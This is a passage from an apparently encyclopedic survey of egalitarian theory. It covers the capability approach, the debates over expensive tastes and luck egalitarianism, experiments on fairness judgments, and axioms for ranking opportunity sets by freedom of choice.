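Parasites and metabolism are personal conversion factors, but others are social or environmental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lacks the capability to do so because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. Another woman may live close to one but lack the capability because she risks violence if she votes.

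Other people's wealth can also change what a person can do with a given income. Adam Smith observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom. Sen drew on this point to answer Rhodes Boyson, a British minister who mocked the idea of relative poverty in 1984 by telling Parliament that Americans on the poverty line earned more than 50 times the average Indian income. Sen replied that visiting friends or following what others are talking about takes more money in a country where most people have transport and televisions. Two people can therefore be equally poor in what they can do, even if one has a much higher income.

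### Fasting, starving and the value of options

A woman who is too poor to buy food and a man who is fasting for religious reasons can be equally undernourished. An evaluator who looks only at their nourishment cannot tell them apart, but their capability sets differ because the man has the option to eat.

Sen suggested two ways to take account of this. One is to value a person's options as well as the life she leads. If she chooses life A when B, C and D are also available, and the other three then disappear, she still has what she chose, but Sen thought it reasonable to say that she has lost something. The other is to describe functionings more fully. Going without food when one could eat is fasting, which is a different functioning from starving. Under either method, an evaluator has to know what else the person could have done. Comparing sets of options raises formal difficulties that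 theorists have studied since 1990.

The man who fasts may also be pursuing something other than his own well-being. Sen separated *well-being*, how well a person's own life goes, from *agency*, the person's pursuit of whatever goals they value. Each can be assessed by what the person achieves or by what they are free to achieve. A doctor who leaves a safe job to fight an epidemic illustrates the four combinations.

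| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | How healthy and rested she is | The healthy and restful lives open to her, including the one she gave up |
| Agency | How far she stops the epidemic | What she could do to stop it |

Her well-being falls when she leaves, but she achieves something she cares about more. If the government barred doctors from the area, she would be healthier but less free as an agent. A capability set in Sen's sense describes her freedom to achieve well-being, so it does not cover everything she could accomplish for other people.

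Options also matter less for someone who cannot choose among them. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, notes that capability theorists agree on looking mainly at functionings for infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. She argues that functionings can matter for other adults too, since people systematically make mistakes that harm their own interests. She adds that a generous welfare state may fairly require people to learn to read or to learn to speak a language they need for work. A capability theory can therefore include some paternalism, although Nussbaum treats the focus on choice as essential to the approach.

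### Choosing and weighing functionings

The number of things a person can do or be is almost endless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the ability to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid, which hardly matters, and a husband's ability to use violence at home, which nobody should promote. So an evaluator has to select the capabilities that count before weighing them against one another.

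As with primary goods, an evaluator needs no weights when one life has more of some valued functioning and no less of any other. For harder cases, Sen suggested agreeing on a range of weights instead of an exact weight. For example, one person might be fully nourished and take two trips, while another is 75% nourished and takes four. If a trip is worth w percentage points of nourishment, their scores are 100 + 2w and 75 + 4w, and the first person is better off whenever w is below 12.5. People who agree only that w lies between 5 and 10 can therefore rank the two. If they agree only that it lies between 5 and 20, they have to leave the pair unranked, which Sen did not consider a failure.

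Sen allowed the source of the weights to vary with the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know how a person sees her own position can use that person's considered values. To count the poor, it makes more sense to use standards that most of the society shares. Sen cited Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley's *Poor Britain* (1985), which used questionnaires to establish what people regarded as necessary and found considerable agreement. About a seventh of the population, five million adults and two and a half million children, fell short of those standards.

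Sen often did not combine the figures. In the early 1980s, life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. But China had suffered a major famine from 1959 to 1961, and its citizens had less access to news. Sen thought he could learn more from these separate facts than from national income, for which the World Bank's figures were inconsistent. The Bank's growth rates implied that India had been much richer than China in 1960, but other estimates did not show this.

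Nussbaum, by contrast, proposed a list. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she named ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health, including adequate food and shelter
- bodily integrity, including freedom of movement and safety from assault
- using the senses, imagination and thought, with the education this requires
- emotional attachment to people and things
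- practical reason, meaning the ability to form and reflect on a plan of life
- affiliation, or living with others on terms of respect
- living in relation to animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work

Nussbaum selects her ten central capabilities by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. Governments owe every person a threshold level of all ten, and each country sets the exact thresholds through its own political and legal institutions. A large amount of one capability cannot make up for falling below the threshold in another, so she can identify injustice without combining the capabilities into an index. For example, a government still owes freedom of movement to a woman who is well fed but forbidden to leave her house.

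But a poor country may be unable to bring everyone up to all ten thresholds, and the list gives no basis for deciding whether to build the clinic or the school first. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic, since any option denies somebody what justice requires. Like weights, the thresholds also partly determine how much is spent on each capability. If a country promises twelve years of schooling instead of six, it may have to spend on teachers what it could have spent on nurses.

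Sen accepted lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose but objected to a permanent list that theorists draw up without public discussion, because people may come to value things differently as they debate them and as their circumstances change.

### Did Sen have a capability theory?

Many commentators have treated Sen's refusal to fix a list of capabilities or their weights as unfinished work. Baujard and Gilardone (2015) argue in *Sen is not a capability theorist* that this misreads him. In an interview, Sen thumped the table and protested that he was not a capability theorist.

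On one definition, a capability theory has the same structure as welfarism. The theorist defines each person's advantage in terms of capabilities instead of utility, then chooses a rule for combining everyone's advantages. Sen supplied neither the definition nor the rule. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he described three children who claim the same flute. Anne can play it, Bob has no other toys, and Carla made it. Different principles favour different children, and Sen did not use capabilities to decide who should get it.

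Baujard and Gilardone read Sen as using capability to show that utility leaves out relevant facts, and as proposing public reasoning in its place. People should take part in deciding what counts in judging their lives. They might settle on capabilities, or on a minimum of utility together with certain freedoms, so an expert who insists on capabilities in advance is making that decision for them.

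This reading helps Sen answer the philosopher Ian Carter's charge of paternalism. Suppose officials' list of capabilities includes having a job but not caring for a sick mother. Their policies will then make jobs easier to get and care harder to provide, whatever the mother's daughter thinks. Baujard and Gilardone accept that the charge is serious for theories with a fixed list, but Sen has no such list and would include the daughter in the discussion.

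This reading fits Sen's refusals well, but it may go too far in treating capability as a mere step in an argument. In the same interview, he said that capability is a relevant space to look at "in a way that the utility space is not". That is a substantive claim about what public reasoning should consider, even if he left the conclusion open. Robeyns (2017), in *Core Ideas and the Framework*, draws a simpler distinction between the capability approach, which is a general framework, and a capability theory, which is a specific use of it, such as Nussbaum's account of justice. On this view, critics can fairly ask for a list only from someone who offers a theory. However, a council cannot decide from the framework alone whether Ana or Dina should get its money.

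### Benefits without choice

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Sen had identified the right area, between goods and utility, but had described it too narrowly. In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities* (1990), he called what goods do for people *midfare*. A baby gets nourishment from milk, not just pleasure, but she does not get it by exercising a capability. Adults benefit in the same way from a nutrient drip, or from living where nobody catches malaria. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" view, on which benefits count only if people obtain them through their own activity. He proposed equal access to advantage instead.

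Sen replied in 1993 that he had never intended this. He argued that active choice is only one part of freedom, and that people also become freer when others bring about what they would have chosen, such as the eradication of malaria. This accommodates Cohen's cases but stretches the meaning of "freedom". A villager who had no say in a mosquito programme is healthier because of it, yet it seems odd to call her health an exercise of her freedom.

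Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, defends capabilities without broadening the meaning of the word. She agrees with Cohen that freedom requires control and that people can benefit from things they do not control, but she treats capabilities as a goal of public policy rather than a complete account of well-being. She considers a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she likes because volunteers always help her. Sen did not distinguish this woman from someone whose servants must obey, but Begon does, because the volunteers may lose interest and the woman should not have to work to keep their goodwill.

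That is a good reason to give people secure entitlements to help. It is less convincing for malaria, because nobody needs personal control over whether the disease is present. An evaluator can cover both cases by recording functionings alongside capabilities, as Robeyns recommends. An evaluator who does this accepts Cohen's main point but need not use his term.

### Resources or welfare under another name

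In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Dworkin argued that equality of capability is not a distinct ideal. If it means that people should be equally able to achieve happiness, self-respect and whatever else they value, it is the same as equality of welfare. If it means that they should have equal means, including health and talents, to pursue these things, it is the same as the equality of resources he already defended.

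Sen answered in *The Idea of Justice* that even if equal resources and equal capabilities always coincided, resources would still be only means. The two can also differ, since Dworkin's insurance market can leave a disabled person with less wealth than others. Equal capability also differs from equal welfare, as Sen's case of the cheerful disabled man had shown. Dworkin's challenge is stronger when an evaluator must combine several capabilities, because weights that follow each person's preferences seem to lead back towards welfarism, as they do with Rawls's index.

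Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who studied under Rawls, gave a different defense of resources in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002). He argued that a resource theorist can take different needs into account when judging institutions. If everyone pays for a transport system that only able-bodied people can use, disabled people get less than their fair share. But he denied that justice generally requires society to make up for natural misfortune. He also thought that capability theorists would have to rank people's natural endowments, and that a state that did so would insult those it ranked lowest.

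Officials can often avoid the insult. To decide that a station needs a lift, they only have to find out who cannot reach the platform, without ranking anyone's endowments. Pogge's transport example also relies on knowing what different people can do with the system, which is information about capabilities. In such cases the two views lead to much the same policy. They differ over someone whose illness no institution caused and whose treatment is expensive. On Sen's view her limited capability is itself a reason to help her, whereas on Pogge's view she first has to show that the institutions treat her unfairly.

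### Whose values?

Rawls worried that a government which judged people by their capabilities would need a complete view of the good life, which citizens of a free society do not share. Sen replied that a capability set leaves the choice of life open. A monk and a banker can both use the ability to read without approving of each other's aims. Nussbaum instead borrowed Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for their own reasons. She hoped that they could accept her list of capabilities in this way. Some of its items, such as play or a relationship with nature, seem less likely to win general agreement than food and safety.

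In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls added that the approach would require more information than a society could obtain. Sen's work on India partly answers this. Researchers who wanted to know whether families favoured boys learned little from household income, since it does not show who eats what. Figures on deaths, illness and undernourishment were easier to get, and they showed that girls and women did worse. But these figures measure functionings, and Rawls's objection is stronger against measuring capabilities, because statistics on what people do rarely show what else they could have done. For survival and nourishment, the difference between functioning and capability is small, because few people who could have them choose not to.

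In a 1993 review, the economist Robert Sugden doubted that Sen's framework was usable, given how much reasonable people disagree about what makes a good life. In 2006 he objected to Sen's description of capabilities as freedoms to live in ways people "have reason to value". He argued that if somebody else decides what a person has reason to value, that judgement can override what she wants. He preferred to count people's opportunities to get whatever they might turn out to want.

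Sen answered that the reasons should be people's own, tested by reflection and public debate. In his 1985 lectures he had already argued that an evaluator is paternalistic if he rejects a person's considered judgement of her life, but not if he rejects her pleasures or desires as a measure of it, because she may not judge her life by them herself.

This protects a person who is assessing her own life, but in a public comparison common weights can still conflict with some people's priorities, as they can in Rawls's index. Suppose an assembly decides that a bus trip is worth 10 percentage points of nourishment, so that being fully nourished with two trips counts as better than being 75% nourished with four. A woman who needs all four trips to visit her mother may value each at 20 points and rank the two lives the other way. The assembly can overrule her by applying its own weight, or it can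 accept only comparisons on which everybody's weights agree, which respects her judgement but leaves the two lives unranked.

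## Expensive tastes and personal responsibility, 1981–2026

Measures of income, welfare and capability describe a person's current position but not how she reached it. Carl, whose expensive tastes make him the least satisfied person in the earlier table, may have grown up with those tastes or worked to acquire them. Many people would judge his claim to help differently in the two cases. Since 1981, philosophers and economists have disagreed about whether an evaluator needs this history and how to use it.

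### Louis and the case against equal welfare

*What Is Equality?* (Dworkin, 1981) describes Louis, who deliberately cultivated a taste for ancient claret and plovers' eggs, hoping to make his life better in some way. He now needs them to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Suppose he once needed an income of 100 to reach that level, like everyone else, and now needs 150. A government that equalised welfare would have to take money from other people and give it to him. Dworkin thought egalitarians would reject this.

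Dworkin also doubted that anyone could find a suitable measure of welfare. One candidate is how successful people think their lives are as a whole. He imagined Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, health and day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks that any busy life is valuable. Jill expects far more of a life, so she gives her own a low rating. They differ only in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable, so Dworkin saw no reason to move money from Jack to Jill.

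He concluded that such judgements matter for equality only if they reflect what people can reasonably regret. Nobody can reasonably regret not having the life that an unfairly large share of resources would have bought. An evaluator therefore has to know what a fair share is before she can measure this kind of success, so she cannot use success to define a fair share.

Dworkin's own account of fair shares depends on a "cut" between a person and her circumstances. Her tastes, ambitions and convictions belong to the person, while her wealth, health and talents belong to her circumstances. She can claim compensation through the hypothetical insurance market for poor circumstances, but not for expensive tastes. Dworkin made an exception for cravings that a person wishes he did not have, such as a longing for hard-to-find music that interferes with the life he wants, and treated them as handicaps.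 The test is whether the person identifies with the taste, and because Louis identifies with his, he gets no extra resources.

### Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare

An egalitarian has to choose between welfare and resources, and also between giving people equal amounts and giving them equal opportunities. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, argued that Dworkin had conflated these two distinctions. Dworkin's equality of resources allows for people's choices, but the equality of welfare he attacked does not. Arneson defended equal opportunity for welfare, which also allows for people's choices.

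Arneson defined welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would have after calm, well-informed reflection, allowing for preferences that reflection could not realistically change. For example, someone whose taste for cheap thrills is fixed gains more from a bottle of jug wine than from a volume of Shelley. Arneson used decision trees to compare opportunities. In this invented example, Lena and Tom are 18 and can either train for a profession or start work at once. The figures are levels of lifetime welfare.

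| Choice | Lena | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 80% chance of 10, 20% chance of 5 (expected: 9) | 50% chance of 12, 50% chance of 6 (expected: 9) |
| Start work | 6 | 6 |

A full tree would continue through every later choice. In this short one, the best option is worth 9 to each of them and the second-best is worth 6, so their opportunities are equal. If Lena trains and Tom starts work, he can expect less welfare but has no claim to compensation. By the same reasoning, Louis has no claim either, provided he had the same options as other people before he acquired his taste.

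If both train, Tom may end up with 12 and Lena with 5 through luck alone. Arneson's condition compares expected values, so it permits this gap, as Dworkin's ex ante test does.

Arneson also considered how well people can use their options. Tom may be unable to calculate that training is better, or he may have been born with little willpower. Arneson would have society adjust for such differences, so that people who behave as prudently as one can reasonably expect of them have the same prospects. Guardrails at a cliff edge and compulsory saving for old age are examples of such adjustments.

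This makes the view more lenient towards imprudent people than it first appears, but much harder to apply, because an evaluator has to know each person's options, her skill in choosing among them, and how far she is responsible for lacking that skill. Arneson admitted that governments are "staggeringly ignorant" of such facts and may have to use resources as a rough proxy. He also accepted that if nobody controls what they choose, equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare.

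### Cohen's cut between choice and luck

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agreed with Dworkin that Louis should get nothing extra. Dworkin's reason was that Louis has an expensive taste, while Cohen's was that Louis chose to develop it. Cohen argued that egalitarians should separate the effects of choice from the effects of luck, and that people can be unlucky in their tastes as well as in their health or talents.

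The two cuts give different results for a man who loves photography but cannot afford it, while another man loves fishing, which is cheap because enough people fish for manufacturers to make the equipment in bulk. This situation passes Dworkin's envy test, since the photographer could go fishing as easily as anyone else. But he hates fishing and cannot help it, so Cohen would subsidise his photography, much as communities already subsidise leisure facilities.

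Cohen thought Dworkin's exception for cravings was plausible only because people do not usually choose them. Some people with a craving never reflect on it enough to disown it, and it would be unfair to refuse them help for that reason. A man with an expensive taste in music, on the other hand, typically does not wish to lose it and regrets only that it is expensive.

Cohen thought welfare alone was too narrow a measure. He described a man who cannot walk and, like Sen, held that egalitarians would give him a wheelchair however happy he was or could easily become. The man can also move his arms better than most people, but doing so causes severe pain afterwards that only an expensive medicine can prevent. Egalitarians would pay for the medicine too, although he is able to move his arms. Cohen argued that describing him as lacking the resource of moving without pain expresses a concern for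 welfare in the language of resources. He therefore proposed *equal access to advantage*, with advantage covering both resources and welfare.

He tested the proposal on Jude, who had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and cultivated a love of bullfights. Even with this taste, Jude needs less money than most people. The table uses invented figures. An equal share of resources is 100, which is also what most people need to reach an ordinary level of welfare. The lower four rows give the income each man would receive, ignoring any limit on the total.

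| | Louis | Jude | Photographer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income needed at first | 100 | 40 | 150 |
| Income needed now | 150 | 70 | 150 |
| Equal welfare | 150 | 70 | 150 |
| Equal resources | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal opportunity for welfare | 100 | 40 | 150 |
| Equal access to advantage | 100 | 70 to 100 | 150 |

Jude chose his taste, so equal opportunity for welfare leaves him with 40. Cohen saw no injustice in paying for Jude's trips to Spain, since Jude would still have less money than other people and no more welfare. But Jude needs so little money for his welfare that Cohen thought he could reasonably accept less than a full share. Cohen had no way to weigh resources against welfare, so he had no method for choosing a figure between 70 and 100. He regretted the "unlovely heterogeneity" of his measure, which brings back the indexing problem Rawls and Sen had faced.

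Scanlon doubted that choice was the right explanation. He had argued in 1975 that the strength of a claim depends on how urgent the interest is by a standard other people can share. A man's willingness to give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god does not make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to food. On this view, plovers' eggs are too peripheral an interest to ground a claim, however Louis came to want them, and photography may be too. Cohen kept his emphasis on choice but widened it to include what a person would choose. In 1989 he therefore thought it mattered whether someone would refuse a free therapy that removed his expensive taste.

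### The exchange of 2004

Cohen revised his view in "Expensive Taste Rides Again", and Dworkin replied in the same volume, *Dworkin and His Critics* (2004). Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, reconstructs the dispute using an example of two men who have £10 each. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, and Harry gets the reverse. A steak costs £10 and a hamburger £2, so Steve can reach 10 units and Harry 50.

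Steve deliberately acquired his taste when steaks also cost £2, and he could not have foreseen the rise in price. For Cohen, a claim depends on whether a person is responsible for his taste being expensive, not for having it, so Steve has a claim. Dworkin called Steve's misfortune bad price luck, as distinct from bad luck in having the preference. Arneson had described a similar case in 1989. Two poor tribes differ only in that their religious ceremonies require different cactus products, and the price of one product suddenly rises. He thought that the tribe facing the higher price could ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion.

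In *Sovereign Virtue*, Dworkin argued that other people's tastes are neither fair nor unfair to anyone, but help determine what a fair share is, as in his island auction. Cohen saw a rise in price as another piece of luck. Steve should pay the price of steak if it measures what other people give up when he eats one, but their preferences set that price, and he can't control them. Dworkin's position is easier to defend in Steve's case than in the photographer's, because the photographer has no cheaper pastime that he likes.

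Cohen's other revision went further. He separated tastes that express a judgement of value from "brute" tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, which he did not particularly approve of. In 1989 he had refused to compensate people for tastes they chose to develop. By 2004 he thought that people who develop an expensive taste because they judge its object valuable may have a claim, since expecting them to give it up would mean asking them to accept "an alienation from what is deep in them". Cohen now supported compensation for the same reason Dworkin opposed it, that people identify with their tastes.

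This makes Louis a problem again, since he too was trying to improve his life. Dworkin had already argued that equal opportunity for welfare amounts to equal welfare, because people choose new tastes on the basis of deeper ones they did not choose. Cohen answered that the two ideals would differ in principle even if they never differed in practice. He still denied compensation to snobs who want something because it is expensive, and to people who gamble on being able to afford a taste later. Dworkin found this puzzling, because their tastes involve judgements of value too.

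Knight argues that the exception for judgements is very hard to limit. Someone who first tries Diet Coke out of curiosity has judged that it is worth finding out how it tastes. If it is unreasonable to expect people to act against their judgements, this person should not have to bear the expense of the resulting taste either. Almost every chosen taste would then qualify for the exception. Knight suggests that a strong judgement may reduce a person's responsibility, to a degree that depends on how hard it would have been to act otherwise. This is more consistent than Cohen's rule, but it cannot settle Louis's case without a theory of responsibility.

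### Roemer's types and ranks

Roemer offered a four-step method that a government could use without waiting for philosophers to agree on free will. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer 2002) gives the formal version, and his essay in the Boston Review explains it for general readers.

1. Society lists the circumstances for which it does not hold people responsible, such as their parents' income.
2. It divides people into *types*, so that everyone in a type has the same circumstances.
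3. It ranks the members of each type by their effort.
4. It chooses the policy that makes outcomes as equal as possible between people at the same rank in different types.

In Roemer's main example, the median 60-year-old white female college professor has smoked for 8 years, and the median 60-year-old black male steelworker for 30. Roemer treats these two people as equally responsible for their smoking, because nobody is responsible for how much her type smokes. If society pays the professor's medical costs when she gets lung cancer, it should also pay the steelworker's. Someone who has smoked more than most members of her type may receive less help.

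Ranks matter because effort depends on circumstances. Roemer imagines an advantaged type whose efforts are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and a disadvantaged type whose efforts are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25. A person with an effort of 1.25 ranks at the top of the disadvantaged type, but would rank only a quarter of the way up the advantaged type.

Suppose the types are equally large and a person's wage is 10 times her effort plus the amount the government spent on her schooling. The government can spend an average of 10 per child.

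| Rank within type | Advantaged, equal spending | Disadvantaged, equal spending | Both types, Roemer's policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 20 | 12.5 | 16.25 |
| Middle | 25 | 17.5 | 21.25 |
| Highest | 30 | 22.5 | 26.25 |

With equal spending, any two people who make the same effort earn the same wage, so someone who thinks that pay should follow the amount of effort would keep spending equal. Roemer would spend 13.75 on each disadvantaged child and 6.25 on each advantaged one, which equalises wages at every rank. The example assumes that spending does not affect effort, although his model allows it to.

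Usually no policy can equalise outcomes at every rank. Roemer then takes the worst-off type at each rank and chooses the policy that makes the average of these outcomes as high as possible:

maximise ∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(p, φ) dp,

where vₜ(p, φ) is the outcome for people at rank p in type t under policy φ. The formula applies maximin to differences between types and averages over differences in effort.

It also needs information that welfarists leave out. Suppose four people, two in each of two types, have outcomes of 10, 10, 20 and 20. If each type has one person with 10 and one with 20, the worst outcome across types is 10 at the lower rank and 20 at the higher, and the average of these is 15. If one type has both 10s and the other both 20s, the worst outcome is 10 at both ranks, so the average is 10. The total, maximin and leximin rank the two societies equally. Roemer and Trannoy (2014), in *Equality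 of Opportunity*, likewise conclude that judging policies requires more information than final welfare.

The result depends heavily on the list of circumstances. Everything missing from the list, including natural talent and luck, counts as effort. Roemer calls this a politically conservative assumption because it reduces what society owes. If doctors learned to measure people's susceptibility to nicotine, he would add it to the list, and some smokers would no longer be responsible for what had looked like a choice. If the listed circumstances explained everything people do, nothing would count as effort.

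Age raises a similar difficulty. In one example, Roemer uses years of schooling as the measure of effort. But a Stanford University guide to equal opportunity in education points out that children who would rather play than study do not seem responsible for that choice, at least until a certain age.

Roemer holds adults responsible for expensive ambitions if they have had equal opportunities. In the Boston Review essay, a parent gives extra help to the children who need it and then writes a will. One child has become a music teacher, another wants to climb Everest, and the third, who has no special talent, hopes to be a concert violinist. Roemer thinks most people would divide the estate equally, although the teacher is much more likely to succeed.

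### Harshness, pity and equality between citizens

In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson attacked what she called *luck egalitarianism*, the view that people should not be worse off than others through bad luck but must bear the consequences of their choices. She counted Arneson, Cohen, Roemer and Dworkin among its supporters, though Dworkin later rejected the label.

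Anderson thought the view treats imprudent people far too harshly. If an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash, the ambulance crew may leave him to die at the roadside, because he must bear the consequences of his choice. A woman who gives up paid work to look after her children or a sick parent has also made a choice, so under this view she has no claim to help if it leaves her poor and dependent on her partner.

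She found the treatment of unlucky people insulting. She imagined a State Equality Board sending money to disabled people, with a letter explaining that their lives are less worth living, and to ugly people, with a letter explaining that nobody wants their company. She argued that compensation on these grounds expresses a condescending pity for the people who receive it.

Anderson instead proposed *democratic equality*, under which a society should guarantee everyone, throughout life, the capabilities needed to take part as an equal citizen and to escape oppression. A wheelchair user can then demand access to public buildings as a citizen, without anyone judging how good her life is. The driver keeps his claim to medical care. Carl's tastes, chosen or not, give him no claim as long as he can take part as an equal.

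In "What Is Egalitarianism?" (2003), Samuel Scheffler argued that the distinction between choice and luck matters less morally than luck egalitarians claim. People's choices depend on unchosen traits such as temperament, and some of their talents are as much a part of who they are as their values. He understood equality as an ideal of living together without rank or domination. Distribution matters, in his view, because large gaps in wealth threaten such relationships.

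Luck egalitarians can answer the charge of harshness in two ways. Cohen had said in 1989 that equality has to give way when other values are more important, so a society may rescue the driver out of humanity. This saves the driver's life, but as an act of mercy, whereas Anderson wanted treatment to be his right. The other answer is that responsibility comes in degrees. Arneson expects only as much prudence as is reasonable for each person, and under Roemer's method a steelworker who has smoked for 30 years may get full treatment. Neither answer helps the woman who knowingly gives up her job to care for others, unless the care she provides itself gives her a claim.

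Officials can often avoid this insult, and the similar one that Pogge sees in the capability approach. But some policies require people to reveal their own failings. Jonathan Wolff pointed out in 1998 that if society helps only those who cannot find work, an unemployed person has to show that nobody wants her labour, which is humiliating even if the official is polite.

Luck egalitarians also argue that justice requires more than equal standing. If two societies have no contact and one is poor only because its soil is bad, no relationship between their members is unequal, yet many people would consider the difference unfair. An evaluator can accept both ideals, but she then needs information about people's standing towards one another as well as their shares and choices.

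### What people judge to be fair

Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel tested whether people treat needs and tastes alike. In "On Dividing Justly" (1984), they asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. In the needs version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones absorbs 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith absorbs 50 from each fruit of either kind. In the tastes version, Jones detests avocados and is willing to pay twice as much for a grapefruit as Smith is for either fruit.

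| Division | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each gets half of both fruits | 8% | 9% |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 0% | 4% |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 82% | 28% |
| Jones gets 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 8% | 24% |
| Jones gets all the grapefruit, Smith all the avocados | 2% | 35% |

Giving Jones 8 grapefruit equalises the benefit, which is 800 milligrams each in the needs version. Support for this division fell from 82% in that version to 28% when the difference was one of taste. Because the numbers were the same in both versions, a rule that uses only utilities cannot explain the change.

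The most popular division in the tastes version gives the largest total benefit. Dworkin's auction would also produce it, since both fruits would sell at the same price and each man would buy 12 of the fruit this division gives him. We cannot tell from the answers which reason people had in mind. Respondents were also not told that either man had chosen his tastes. Those who treated taste differently from metabolism may have assumed that people can control their tastes, as Cohen's cut would require. They may also have agreed with Dworkin that tastes do not justify claims, or with Scanlon that health is more urgent.

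Later experiments studied luck and effort in earning money. Alexander Cappelen, Astri Drange Hole, Erik Sørensen and Bertil Tungodden (2007) had 96 students in Bergen choose how much to invest, then randomly doubled or quadrupled each investment. Pairs of students pooled their earnings, and each proposed a division. Suppose one student invests 200 and doubles it, and the other invests 100 and quadruples it, so that each earns 400. Dividing the total in proportion to investment would give them about 533 and 267, while an equal split and a split in proportion to earnings would both give them 400 each. Cappelen and colleagues compared many such pairs and estimated that about 44% of the students favoured equal division, 38% division by investment, and 18% division by earnings.

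So fewer than half of them applied the distinction between choice and luck. Cappelen, Sørensen, Tungodden and James Konow (2013) then studied people who chose between a safe payment and a gamble. Many participants cared only about whether everyone had faced the same options, but most favoured some redistribution after the gambles. Many also treated inequality between lucky and unlucky risk-takers differently from inequality between people who had made different choices. This gives some support to Fleurbaey's view that lucky gamblers should share with unlucky ones, rather than Dworkin's view that they should not.

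Views also differ between countries. Ingvild Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) asked nationally representative samples of about 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians to decide whether to redistribute earnings between two workers. In one version a lottery had decided who got the money, and in another the more productive worker got it.

| Fairness view | United States | Norway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal pay in both versions | about 15% | over a third |
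| Equal pay after luck, more for the productive | about 38% | about 43% |
| No redistribution in either version | about 29% | about 14% |

In a 2022 working paper, *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden extended this design to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The source of an inequality affected people's decisions much more than the cost of redistributing. People in Western countries were the most likely to hold that productivity justifies higher pay but luck does not, while many people elsewhere preferred either equality or no redistribution. But productivity depends on talent as well as effort, so people who rewarded it were not necessarily applying Cohen's cut.

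Peter Andre's *Shallow Meritocracy* (2025) comes closer to testing Roemer's idea. Americans decided how much two workers deserved after unequal pay rates had discouraged one of them from working hard. They rewarded the disadvantaged worker's effort no more generously than the other's, so they compared how much each had worked, whereas Roemer compares how hard each had tried given the circumstances. Some thought fairness required this. Others understood that circumstances had affected the workers' choices, but could not tell how much the disadvantaged worker would have done at an equal pay rate. Roemer's ranks provide an estimate of this, at least where enough others share the worker's circumstances.

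## Ranking sets of options by freedom of choice, 1990 onward

Arneson's opportunities and Sen's capability sets both cover what people could have chosen as well as what they ended up with. Anyone who compares people in these terms has to rank sets of options. This is easy when one set contains everything in the other, as Nadia's contained everything in Omar's. It is harder to compare a villager who can farm, fish or weave with a city-dweller who can drive a taxi or work in a shop.

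Consumer theory values a set of options by the one the person would pick, so removing the others does not lower the set's value. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, argued that this may be right about her interests but does not show that she is as free as before. How much freedom she has is a separate question from how much it matters to her well-being.

### Why three axioms lead to counting

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set out to rank finite sets by freedom alone. Write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if they offer the same. They proposed three axioms:

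- **No choice:** {x} ∼ {y}. Sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- **Some choice:** {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- **Independence:** A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, for any z in neither set. Adding the same new option to two sets keeps their order.

Suppose the options are ways of getting to work, and that the ranking is transitive.

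1. By No choice, {bus} ∼ {train} ∼ {bicycle}.
2. Add the bicycle to {bus} and {train}. By Independence, {bus, bicycle} ∼ {train, bicycle}. Adding the bus to {train} and {bicycle} gives {bus, train} ∼ {bus, bicycle}, so all three pairs tie.
3. By Some choice, {bus, train} ≻ {bus}. Since all pairs tie and all single options tie, every pair ranks above every single option.
4. Add the bicycle to both sets in step 3. By Independence, {bus, train, bicycle} ≻ {bus, bicycle}, so the full set ranks above every pair.

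The same reasoning works for larger sets, so A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive".

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to see which one leads to ranking sets by counting their options. If adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, only one other ranking is possible, in which all sets tie. If Independence also applies only when options are added, not when they are removed, an evaluator may count up to a limit, so that a fourth option, for example, adds nothing. As long as the No choice axiom is kept, she can do little except count options. Foster concludes that the theorem describes what is left when the informational basis is "unrealistically thin".

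Counting options makes inequality of opportunity much easier to measure. Economists who study income inequality start from the idea that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one reduces it. In 1997 Efe Ok looked for an equivalent principle for options and found that, under several plausible definitions, an equalizing transfer of options makes sense only if sets are ranked by how many options they contain.

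### Awful options and near copies

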